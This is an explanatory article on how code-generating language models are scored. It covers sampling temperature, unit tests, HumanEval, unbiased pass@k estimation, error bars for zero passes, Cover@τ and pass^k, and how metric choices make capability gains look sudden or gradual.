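# Sampled and Graded Metrics for Code Generation, and Whether They Reveal Gradual Capability Gains

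## How a model's program is scored, and why the scores can jump

Language models can write computer programs from descriptions in ordinary language. Researchers run these programs against tests, and the share that passes is the model's score. The score depends on how many programs the researchers sample for each problem and whether a program that fails one test in ten earns any credit. Depending on these choices, the same set of models can appear to gain an ability suddenly or steadily as model size increases.

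### From prompt to program

A language model writes a program one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Given a prompt (the task description and any code that comes with it), the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the next token, and the process repeats until the program is complete. Because each pick is random, the same prompt can produce a correct program on one run and a broken one on the next.

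A setting called temperature (T) controls how random the model's token choices are. If the model gives a token the raw score z, the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose that at T = 1 one token is four times as likely as its only rival. At T = 0.8 the ratio grows to about 5.7, and at T = 0.2 it grows to 1,024, so the rival almost never appears. At T = 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so in principle the model returns the same program every time. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, scored four of their five models this way, with one deterministic program per problem.

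The best temperature depends on how many attempts the model gets. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a family of GPT models that OpenAI trained further on Python code from GitHub. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 when the model got one attempt and 0.8 when it got 100 and only one had to succeed. A higher temperature makes the programs more varied, which helps when there are many attempts because only one has to work.

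### Tests as the judge

A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the output. A program that passes every test for its problem counts as functionally correct. Chen and colleagues preferred this standard to scoring a program's textual similarity to a reference solution, because infinitely many programs compute the same function. They also noted that human developers judge code by tests.

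A program's score depends on the tests, which can pass wrong programs or fail correct ones. There is evidence of both errors in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites an audit in which about one in five "solved" patches were wrong but passed weak tests. It also describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 runs. Of these, 59.4% had material defects in the tests or the problem description. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* adds that models which had seen the problems in training were more likely to pass, because they had information that the underspecified tests required. A low score may therefore reflect defects in the problems as much as the model's ability.

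### HumanEval

HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released with Codex, is the classic test set for this kind of scoring. It has 164 problems, each with a function's name and arguments, a short description of what the function should do, and an average of 7.7 unit tests. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because the training data came from GitHub, which already held solutions to many published contest problems. When generating one program per problem, Codex-12B solved 28.8% of the set. A GPT model of the same size without the extra training on code solved none.

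HumanEval is now mostly of historical interest as a test of leading models. Michels and colleagues give a consensus estimate of 95% or higher for frontier models and attribute most of the remaining errors to noise in the dataset. Measured scores are close to that on HumanEval+, a stricter version that keeps the 164 problems and adds about 764 tests to each, by Jadhav and colleagues' count. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports HumanEval+ scores of 90.73% to 95.24% for eight models, with five attempts per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 94.76%, with a 95% confidence interval of 91.10% to 97.80%, which includes the scores of all the others except o3-pro. On the paper's own benchmark of business tasks, the same eight models scored from 19.31% to 66.50%.

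In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark "saturated" when the top models score near the ceiling and can't be reliably told apart. They name HumanEval as an example, and found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. Saturation affects the top of the scale, but the problem with jumps mostly begins at the bottom, where early or small models score zero. HumanEval is still a good example for explaining that problem because its tasks are short and its early results are well documented.

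### The success probability

The success probability p is the chance that one program, sampled from a given model with a given prompt and sampling setting, passes all the tests of one problem. Chen and colleagues reported Codex-12B's p for three HumanEval problems. It was 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list and 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions. For the hardest of the three, it was 0.005, or one success in 200 tries. The prompt for that problem contained a function that splits a string into groups of three characters and rotates each group, and the model had to write the function that undoes the rotation.

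A model's p can fall quickly as tasks get longer. When the same researchers chained simple string operations (such as "convert the string to lowercase"), each additional operation cut Codex-12B's pass rate by a factor of two to three. The prompt also affects p, so a model's p on a problem means little unless the prompt is fixed. Jadhav and colleagues gave five models the HumanEval+ problems in 27 wordings that varied the output format, the assigned persona and the urgency of the request. GPT-4o-mini's score ranged from 70.1% to 84.8%, and o3-mini's from 59.8% to 91.5%.

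An evaluator can't observe p directly, only the pass rate, which is the share of sampled programs that passed. With one sample, the pass rate on a problem can only be 0 or 1. Suppose the evaluator draws one program for the string-rotation problem and one for a problem that Codex-12B could never solve. In 199 cases out of 200, both programs will fail, and the evaluator won't be able to tell which problem the model can sometimes solve.

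More samples recover it, though slowly. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n of them is (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.005, that chance is still 61% after 100 attempts and 37% after 200, and it falls to 5% only after about 600. An evaluation's resolution is the smallest success probability it can detect, or the smallest difference between two. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that, with n samples per problem, a pass rate below 1/n will probably show up as zero. This is a little loose, since the chance of a zero at exactly 1/n is about 37%, but it gives the right order of magnitude. The paper used at least 16,384 samples per problem for each model.

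*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) tested how often an observed zero hides a small p, using mathematics problems. The researchers collected 1,000 problems on which Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had given no correct answer in 128 attempts, then drew new batches of 128 from the same model with the same settings. A new batch contained at least one correct answer for about 19.5% of the problems, so for roughly a fifth of them the original zero was due to chance.

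### Emergent abilities

Low resolution matters when researchers compare models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. The paper describes emergence as sharp, meaning that performance stays near chance up to some scale and then climbs well above it. It also describes emergence as unpredictable, meaning that nobody could have foreseen the climb by extrapolating from the smaller models.

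Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers is one example of sharpness. The accuracy of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. The Word in Context test is an example of unpredictability. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given a single example, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without any major change of architecture.

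A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), likewise treats abruptness and unpredictability as central. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) objects that Wei and colleagues' definition describes the shape of a graph and leaves out what happens inside the model. That seems fair, but a definition based on graphs is the useful one for a study of metrics, because changing the metric alters the graph, not the model.

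A made-up case shows how a jump can arise from counting alone. Take four models, each larger than the last, and let p be the same on all 164 HumanEval problems, growing tenfold with each model from 0.0005 to 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5. With one program per problem, the expected number of solved problems is 0.08, 0.8, 8 and 82. The two smaller models would most likely solve zero or one problem, the third about 5% of them, and the fourth about 50%. Someone who saw only the first two scores would have little reason to expect the fourth. With 10,000 samples on a single problem, the expected number of passes would be 5, 50, 500 and 5,000, so the tenfold growth would be clear from the smaller models. The curve would still rise sharply at the end on an ordinary axis, but the rise would be predictable.

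Real scores don't always jump. Codex's one-sample score on HumanEval rose smoothly with size, from 2.0% at 12 million parameters to 28.8% at 12 billion. Because problems differ in difficulty, an average over many of them can rise gradually even if the model learns to solve each one fairly suddenly. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that scoring without partial credit might make gradual gains look like emergence, but they thought this was at best an incomplete explanation. The dispute that followed needs its own section.

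### Three ways to measure more finely

An evaluator who wants better resolution can add problems, draw more samples per problem, or give partial credit.

Adding problems makes the estimate of a model's average p more precise. If a model fails all 164 HumanEval problems at one attempt each, its average p could still be as high as 1.8% (the 95% upper confidence bound). With ten times as many problems and no success, the bound falls to about 0.18%. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with more items tended to be less saturated, and they recommend larger test sets for that reason. But a larger set doesn't help distinguish p = 0.005 from p = 0 on any particular problem.

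A sampled metric is computed from many outputs per problem, each marked pass or fail. The best known is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes, averaged over problems. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that EngGPT2-16B-A3B, an open model, scored 45.2% on HumanEval with one attempt and 92.0% with eight, a gap that one sample per problem would not have shown. Sampled metrics can also require every attempt to pass. According to *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-5.4 solved 96.95% of the HumanEval+ problems at least once in five attempts, but only 88.41% on all five. The drawback of sampling is the resources it requires. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that drawing 10 or 20 versions of a function under 20 lines long takes few, whereas tasks that span a whole code repository take many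 to run even once.

A graded metric gives a single output a score between complete failure and complete success, without drawing more samples. The simplest version is the share of unit tests passed. Strict accuracy, by contrast, is the share of problems for which the submitted program passes every test. *SWE-Nexus* (2026), a benchmark of software engineering tasks, reports the effects of extra samples and partial credit on the same problems. On its hard tasks, twelve models using the coding tool Claude Code fully solved 7.4% on average. Four attempts raised that to 10.2%, while partial credit on a single attempt gave 28.1%. The higher score doesn't show that partial credit is the better metric, because it measures something different. Even the top model depended on the metric, since over all tasks Claude Opus 4.8 led on complete solutions and GPT-5.5 led on the graded score.

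Pass/fail scores also discard information when models solve nearly every problem. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used an AI judge to compare pairs of transcripts from problems that models had solved correctly, then used those comparisons to predict how the models would do on harder problems. The prediction error was 5.3 times smaller than that of a baseline that used only the saturated scores. The method failed in some periods, notably when the first reasoning models arrived in early 2025, so it can't simply replace tests.

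Two questions follow for code generation. The first is whether a finer measure turns an apparent jump into a gradual rise, and whether anyone could have used it to predict the rise. The second is whether more samples or partial credit can reveal abilities that a model has but seldom displays, and what a score of zero then means. Chen and colleagues faced the second question when they were collecting extra training problems for Codex. They drew 100 programs per problem from Codex-12B and discarded all problems on which every program failed, judging them either ambiguous or too difficult. By the arithmetic above, a sound problem with p = 0.005 had a 61% chance of being discarded.

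## Pass@k and how to estimate it

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes. If each program passes with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k on a single problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. But the evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate pass@k from a limited number of programs.

### Origins

*SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that translates pseudocode into C++ one line at a time. The system generated up to 100 candidate translations of each line, combined them into whole programs, and compiled and ran these one after another. The paper reports the "success rate at B", the share of test examples for which the system produced an accepted program within B trials. The success rate was about 25% using only the most probable translation of each line, and the best method reached 44.7% within 100 trials.

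This was close to pass@k, though Kulal and colleagues didn't use that name. But their search procedure tried new combinations roughly from most to least probable, so the trials were not independent samples. The system also had to use public tests to choose one final program, which then had to pass hidden tests too.

Chen and colleagues credit the metric to this earlier work, which they say generated k programs per problem, counted a problem as solved if any of them passed, and reported the share of problems solved. This calculation is correct on average but noisy, since each problem contributes either 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues therefore generated more than k programs (200 per problem, for k up to 100) and used a formula that takes all of them into account. *Dr. Boot* (2025) points to a later paper on a code editor that still seems to use the older calculation, which makes results hard to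 compare.

### Counting subsets

Suppose we sample n = 10 programs for a problem, c = 2 of them pass, and we want to estimate pass@k for k = 3. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten programs. In 56 of these groups, all three programs come from the eight failures. The other 64 groups contain at least one passing program, so the estimate of pass@3 is 64/120, or 0.533.

In general, write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate for one problem is

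1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

and the benchmark score is the average of this over all problems. If fewer than k programs failed, every group contains a pass and the estimate is 1. If exactly one program passed, the estimate is k/n. The binomial coefficients become enormous for n = 200, so Chen and colleagues supply code that computes the ratio as a product of c factors, (1 − k/i) for i from n − c + 1 to n. In the example the factors are 6/9 and 7/10, whose product is 0.467, the same as 56/120.

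An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. This one is unbiased because the k programs in any group are independent samples, so the group contains a pass with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The formula scores each group 1 if it contains a pass and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores over all the groups. The scores are correlated because the groups overlap, but the expected value of an average is still the average of the expected values. The overlap does limit how much the averaging helps, because 120 overlapping groups of three drawn from ten programs carry much less information than 120 fresh groups of three would.

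### The plug-in formula and its bias

A more obvious method substitutes the pass rate c/n for p and computes 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. In the example this gives 1 − 0.8^3 = 0.488. This is equivalent to drawing three programs from the ten with replacement, which keeps the share of passing programs at 20% on every draw. Without replacement, each failing program drawn raises the share of passing programs among those that remain.

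If p really is 0.2, the true pass@3 is 0.488. The plug-in formula gives exactly this value when c = 2, but c equals 2 in only about 30% of such experiments, so the example alone can't show which formula is better. Averaged over all the values c can take, the subset formula gives 0.488 and the plug-in formula gives 0.451.

The plug-in estimate falls short because the function (1 − x)^k is convex when k is 2 or more, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph lies above the graph. An observed pass rate below p therefore raises the estimated chance that all k samples fail by more than a pass rate equally far above p lowers it. By Jensen's inequality, this estimated chance is too high on average, so the plug-in estimate of pass@k is too low on average. At k = 1 the function is a straight line and the two formulas agree.

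For large n, the plug-in estimate of pass@k on one problem is too low by roughly k(k − 1)p(1 − p)^(k − 1) / (2n). This error shrinks as n grows, but slowly when k is large. With k = 100, n = 500 and p = 0.01, the estimate averages about 0.60 when the true value is 0.63. Chen and colleagues also found that a gap remained even when n was more than five times k. A model could therefore appear to improve just because someone sampled more programs from it.

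Putting the benchmark's average p into the formula causes the opposite error, an overestimate. Codex-12B's average p on HumanEval was 28.8%. If p had been 0.288 on every problem, pass@10 would have been 97%, but the measured figure was 46.8% because many problems had a p far below the average. Evaluators therefore have to compute pass@k for each problem and then average the results.

### Why k can't exceed n

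An unbiased estimate of pass@k requires at least k samples. For example, with one sample, an estimator can only return one value for a pass and another for a failure. Its expected value is therefore linear in p, the probability that a sample passes, but pass@2 is 2p − p², so the two can't be equal for every p.

The same argument works for any n. The probability of each set of outcomes is a polynomial in p of degree n, so the expected value of any estimator is a polynomial of degree at most n. Pass@k is a polynomial of degree k. Two polynomials that agree for every p between 0 and 1 must have the same degree, so no estimator is unbiased when k is larger than n. Estimating pass@k in that case requires an assumption about how p varies among problems. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), for example, assumes a beta distribution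 and fits it to the observed counts.

### Two sources of error

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in a single experiment. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of error. "Data noise" arises because the benchmark contains a finite set of problems, and another equally good set would give a different score. "Prediction noise" arises because the model writes different programs across attempts at the same problem.

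For pass@1 with N problems and n samples each, the variance of the score is

[ variance of p among problems + (average of p(1 − p)) / n ] / N.

Only the second term contains n. For 164 problems, half with p = 0.9 and half with p = 0.1, the standard error of the score is 3.9 percentage points with one sample per problem. Ten samples per problem reduce it to 3.2, and infinitely many would reduce it only to 3.1. Four times as many problems with one sample each would reduce it to 2.0.

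For larger k, sampling noise can be much worse. With n = k, the estimate for one problem is either 0 or 1, and its standard deviation can be as high as 0.5. If k is large, this worst case falls to about 0.33 at n = 2k and 0.22 at n = 4k. Over 164 problems, the worst-case standard errors are 3.9, 2.5 and 1.7 points. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) uses a worst-case bound of this kind and recommends an n of at least 2k to 4k. Estimates for individual problems are still very uncertain at n = 2k. With 200 samples and k = 100, one passing sample raises a problem's estimate from 0 to 0.5.

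If the evaluator cares only about the problems in the benchmark, and not about generalising to others, only prediction noise matters. Comparing two models on the same problems also removes much of the data noise, because problems that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. For two models near 50% accuracy on HumanEval, Wang calculates that the scores must differ by 11 points to reach the conventional 5% significance level if they are treated as independent, with one sample per problem. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many samples lowers it to between 2 and 4. More sampling is therefore much more useful for comparing two models than for estimating how one would do on new problems.

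All these figures assume that the problems are independent. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested what happens when many problems share a source. On a set of school mathematics problems built from templates, the standard deviation of pass@1 was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. For pass@16, it rose from 2.3 to 5.7. The effect is milder in code benchmarks. All 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 repositories, and 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much precision as 26 drawn at random. Estimating the effect from earlier results and widening the error bars to match worked well for pass@1. For pass@16, however, 95% intervals contained the true score only 76% to 85% of the time when the problems came from 10 or 20 templates.

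### Error bars and Bayesian estimates

The usual error bar is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which assumes the score is roughly normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this works badly on small benchmarks. In simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. If a model gets every question wrong, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width. The paper recommends either the Wilson interval, a standard correction for proportions, or a Bayesian interval.

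The Bayesian method begins with a prior, a distribution describing what the evaluator believes about p before seeing any results. After c passes in n samples, a uniform prior becomes a beta distribution with parameters c + 1 and n − c + 1, whose mean is (c + 1)/(n + 2). In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) propose ranking models by the average of these means and declaring a winner only when the uncertainty intervals don't overlap. With a uniform prior and the same number of samples for every model, this ranking is identical to one by average pass rate. The method adds the intervals and a way to include partial credit or results from an earlier version of a model.

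The researchers tested how quickly rankings of 11 models stabilised on problems from mathematics competitions. On one set of problems, the Bayesian ranking took an average of 27 trials per question to reach its final order, while the best pass@k variant took about 49. This comparison favours the Bayesian method, because the reference order was its own ranking after 80 trials. Pass@8 measures the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct, so a model may lead on it without having the highest average. The proposed interval covers only the noise from sampling on the given questions, so it's too narrow for claims about new ones. In simulations with 30 questions, separating models with true averages of 60.8% and 62.1% at 95% confidence took about 199 trials per question.

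*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a more cautious option, ranking models by the lower end of their intervals. Alternatively, an evaluator can report the probability that one model is better than another, which makes near ties visible.

### Zero passes in 200 samples

Error bars matter most when every sampled program fails. With c = 0, the subset formula gives a pass@k of exactly 0 for every k up to n, and the usual normal interval around the pass rate runs from 0 to 0, even though the true pass rate could still be above 0.

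A better bound is the largest p that would still give a 5% chance of 200 straight failures. Solving (1 − p)^200 = 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence bound of p = 1.49%, or approximately 3/n. At that value of p, pass@100 would be 1 − (1 − 0.0149)^100, or about 78%. A model that fails 200 times in a row could therefore still be one that would usually solve the problem given 100 more attempts. Reducing the upper bound on pass@100 to 10% would take about 2,800 straight failures.

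Other methods give similar limits on p. The two-sided Wilson interval for 0 out of 200 ends at 1.9%, and a one-sided Bayesian bound with a uniform prior is again 1.5%. Under the same prior, the posterior mean of p is 1/202, or 0.5%, but the expected pass@100 is 33%, even though the model has never solved the problem. This high estimate comes mostly from the prior, which treats p as equally likely to be above or below one half. That is a poor starting assumption for a hard problem, and data with no passes do little to correct it.

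Failures on many problems are much more informative about the average than failures on one. If a model failed all 200 attempts on each of a benchmark's 50 problems, any one problem could still have a p of 1.5%, but it would be nearly impossible for all of them to have one that high. The 95% upper bound on average pass@100 would be about 3%.

### Temperature

One Codex model did best at T = 0.2 with one attempt and at T = 0.8 with 100. The greater variety of programs at high temperatures only partly explains this. Jeong (2026) points out in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* that the best temperature for any single problem is the same at every k. Since 1 − (1 − p)^k increases with p, the temperature with the highest p also has the highest pass@k.

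The best temperature for a whole benchmark can change with k because problems respond differently to temperature. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and raising the temperature lowers p from 0.9 to 0.6 on the easy one and raises it from 0.002 to 0.02 on the hard one. Average pass@1 falls from 45% to 31%, but average pass@100 rises from 59% to 93%, since 100 attempts almost certainly solve the easy problem at either temperature. The best temperature can also fall as k grows, as in a case Jeong constructs.

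*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured how the success probability p on each question changes with temperature. The researchers tested four models on code, mathematics and reasoning questions, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly every question had a single best temperature. On some, the model was always right at T = 0 and got worse as the temperature rose. On the rest, it was always wrong at T = 0, but p rose to a peak at some higher temperature before falling again. A failure at T = 0 is therefore weak evidence about p at other temperatures. The researchers also calculated the best possible mix of temperatures for each k. This mix beat any fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some k, but choosing a single temperature to suit each k recovered much of that gain.

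Comparing models at one shared temperature can rank them wrongly. If model B's raw token scores are exactly twice model A's, B at T = 0.8 behaves exactly like A at T = 0.4, because token probabilities depend on the scores divided by T. The two models perform equally well at their own best temperatures, yet a pass@100 test at T = 0.8 could put A well ahead. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) raises this concern about models trained to concentrate their probability on fewer outputs, since a comparison at a fixed temperature doesn't show whether such a model is better or just sampling at a lower effective temperature. Chen and colleagues found that Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on correct standalone functions, did best at a slightly higher temperature than Codex for every k above 1, and they used T = 1 for its pass@100.

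Changing the sampling temperature can shift pass@k by as much as the differences that papers report between models. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning scored 58.3%, 61.4% and 59.1% pass@256 on competition mathematics at temperatures of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A fair comparison requires tuning the temperature separately for each model and k, preferably on problems outside the test set, because picking the best of several noisy test scores inflates the result.

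### Codex's results

The Codex results from 2021 show how much pass@k can add to a single-attempt score. Chen and colleagues reported these figures for HumanEval:

| Parameters | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 2.0% | 3.6% | 8.6% |
| 85 million | 8.2% | 12.8% | 22.4% |
| 300 million | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
| 679 million | 16.2% | 25.7% | 41.0% |
| 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 35.4% | 59.5% |
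| 12 billion | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |

The largest model scored 28.8% with one attempt and 72.3% with 100 (the paper's abstract gives 70.2%). GPT models without the extra training on code stayed near 0% even at k = 100.

On the competition-level problems in APPS, a harder collection of programming problems, Codex-12B's pass@1 was 0.02%, which most evaluations would round to zero. Its pass@100 was 1.05% and its pass@1000 was 3.23%.

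Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k programs is correct, but finding the correct one requires the tests. A programmer using autocomplete usually has no tests and wants one suggestion. Codex-S with 12 billion parameters solved 37.7% of HumanEval with a single sample per problem. Generating 100 programs per problem and keeping the one with the highest average token log-probability raised this to 44.5%, while using the tests to choose raised it to 77.5%.

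## How the number of attempts changes the shape of a progress curve

Drawing many samples lets an evaluator detect small success probabilities, but it doesn't by itself make a progress curve gradual. The table shows how six models, each better than the last, would score on a single problem under three metrics, with unlimited samples so that there is no noise. Pass^10 is the probability that ten independent attempts all pass.

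| p | pass@1 | pass@100 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.634 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.349 |

A reader who saw only pass@100 would think progress ended with the fourth model, although success goes from occasional to usual over the last two. With only pass^10, the same reader would think the ability appeared suddenly in the sixth.

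### More attempts bring the rise forward

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is approximately −p. The chance that all k attempts fail, (1 − p)^k, is therefore close to exp(−kp), which gives

pass@k ≈ 1 − exp(−kp).

The score depends only on the product kp. It reaches 10% when kp is 0.105 and 90% when kp is 2.303, so p has to grow about 22-fold between the two, whatever k is. With k = 100, the rise runs from p = 0.001 to p = 0.023, and with k = 10,000, it runs from 0.00001 to 0.00023. On a logarithmic p axis, a larger k shifts the curve left without changing its shape. On a linear axis, the curve looks steeper because the rise fits into a narrower range of p.

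At the bottom of the curve, pass@k is roughly k times p, the chance that a single attempt passes. More attempts raise the score but barely change its proportional growth. When p rises tenfold from 0.01% to 0.1%, pass@100 rises almost tenfold, from about 1% to 9.5%. An evaluator can measure these higher scores with a reasonable number of problems, which is much harder for 0.01% and 0.1%.

The approximation breaks down when k is small. Rising from 10% to 90% takes a 9-fold increase in p at k = 1 and about a 20-fold increase at k = 10. Extra attempts would therefore stretch the curve a little if p kept multiplying at the same pace, but it can't do so as it approaches 1. If each new model instead multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by a constant factor, more attempts make the curve steeper. Pass@1 then needs an 81-fold rise in the odds to go from 10% to 90%, while pass@100 needs only a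 22-fold rise.

How sudden the rise looks against model size or training compute depends on how p grows. If p is proportional to compute, pass@100 goes from 10% to 90% over a 22-fold increase in compute. If p grows with the square root of compute, the same rise takes about a 480-fold increase, and if p grows with the cube of compute, it takes less than a threefold increase. Pass@10,000 would rise over the same three multiples of compute, but starting from less compute.

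*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* measured the effect of k on real curves. The paper used 128 school mathematics problems and Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

−log(pass@k) = E + A / C^α,

where C is training compute and E, A and α are constants fitted separately for each k. A positive E means that the fitted score levels off below 100% however much compute goes in. For the smallest k, E was about 2, which puts the plateau near 14%. By k = 100 it was approximately zero. The exponent α rose from 0.121 to 0.375 as k grew. At the lower value, ten times the compute shrinks the second term by 24%, and at the higher value by 58%. So more attempts removed the plateau and made the scaling steeper. These are mathematics results from one fairly weak family of models, but they agree with the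 algebra in giving no sign that a larger k makes progress gentler.

### Why benchmark curves are smoother than problem curves

A benchmark score is an average over problems that become solvable at different points, so the spread of difficulty determines how gradually the score rises, while the number of attempts, k, mostly determines when the rise begins. Suppose that difficulty is spread evenly over six orders of magnitude, so that the hardest problem needs a model a million times "larger" than the easiest to have the same probability p of being solved in one attempt. Suppose also that p is proportional to size until it reaches 1. On each problem, pass@100 rises from 10% to 90% over a 22-fold increase in size. On the whole benchmark, the same rise takes nearly five orders of magnitude, at a steady 17 points or so per tenfold increase. With k = 1, the rise would start almost two orders of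 magnitude later and have the same slope in the middle.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares benchmarks by treating a model's score as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. The slope α is shallower when the tasks vary more widely in difficulty. *EdgeBench* (2026), which studies how agents' scores rise over time, proves a related result. Jagged curves for individual tasks average into one smooth S-curve on a logarithmic time axis, provided that the tasks have similar enough midpoints and speeds. If the midpoints are far apart, the average can still be smooth, but it rises over a longer span than any of the individual curves.

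The value of p can vary widely between problems, as it did for GPT-Neo, an open family of models that Chen and colleagues tested alongside Codex. At 125 million parameters, its pass@1 on HumanEval was 0.75% and its pass@100 was 2.97%, far below the 53% expected if p were the same for every problem. Most of the successes must have come from a few problems. Each figure is the best result from three temperatures, so the two may not describe exactly the same p, but that can't account for a gap this large. At 2.7 billion parameters, the scores were 6.41% and 21.37%. Pass@1 had grown 8.5-fold and pass@100 7.2-fold, so the extra attempts raised the scores much more than they changed their proportional growth.

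Codex's pass@1 and pass@100 both followed a smooth S-curve in the logarithm of model size. This is weak evidence that models learn individual problems smoothly, because the average over such a wide mix of problems could rise smoothly even if models learned each one abruptly. A benchmark of near-identical problems, such as adding pairs of three-digit numbers, would be more likely to show a jump if there were one.

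### Cover@τ

Two models with the same pass@1 can succeed on very different distributions of problems. In an example from *Beyond Pass@k*, model A solves every problem with probability p = 0.5 per attempt, while model B has p = 1 on half the problems and p = 0 on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but A's pass@10 is 99.9% and B's is still 50%.

*Beyond Pass@k*, part of a dispute about how reinforcement learning affects a model's abilities, proposes a metric called Cover@τ that shows the whole distribution of p, the probability that one attempt solves a given problem. Cover@τ is the share of problems on which p is at least τ. Model A has p = 0.5 on every problem, so its Cover@τ is 100% for every τ up to 0.5 and zero above that. Model B has p = 1 on half the problems and p = 0 on the rest, so its Cover@τ is 50% for every τ above zero, up to and including 1.

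Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ. On one problem, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is zero at p = 0 and has the derivative k(1 − p)^(k − 1). A function that starts at zero equals the integral of its derivative, so

1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) dτ, with τ running from 0 to p.

We can let τ run all the way to 1 if we multiply the integrand by an indicator that equals 1 when p ≥ τ and 0 otherwise. Now average both sides over the problems. The left side becomes the benchmark's pass@k. On the right only the indicator differs between problems, and its average is the share of problems with p ≥ τ, which is Cover@τ. Hence

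pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) · Cover@τ dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1.

The weights k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) are the density of a beta distribution with parameters 1 and k. At k = 1 the weight is the same everywhere, so pass@1 is the plain area under the Cover@τ curve, which is one half for both model A and model B. As k grows, the weight moves towards τ = 0. At k = 100, 63% of it lies below τ = 0.01, and as k goes to infinity, pass@k approaches the share of problems the model has any chance of solving.

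If one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every τ, its pass@k is at least as high at every k. The converse does not hold, because model A can match or beat model B on pass@k at every k while B is ahead on Cover@τ whenever τ is above 0.5. In that case, increasing k would not reveal B's advantage.

Such reversals also occur in practice. *Beyond Pass@k* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several reinforcement learning methods and tested the results on integration problems. The version trained with GRPO scored higher than the one trained with KL-Cov on pass@1 (59.7% to 58.6%) and Cover@0.2 (66.0% to 62.0%), but lower on Cover@0.8 (48.7% to 56.3%).

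For a single problem, Cover@τ is the most abrupt progress measure possible, because it jumps from 0 to 1 when p crosses τ, however slowly p changes. Any smoothness in a benchmark's Cover@0.8 comes from its problems varying in difficulty. Evaluators also have to estimate whether each problem's p reaches the threshold. If they draw ten programs and count a problem when at least eight pass, a problem with p = 0.7 will wrongly count towards Cover@0.8 about 38% of the time.

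### Requiring every attempt to pass

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task pass, for customer service agents, which users need to work every time. If each attempt passes with probability p, pass^k equals p^k. Given c passes in n attempts, the unbiased estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k attempts that contain only passes. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) shows that substituting the observed pass rate c/n for p overestimates pass^k on average but underestimates pass@k.

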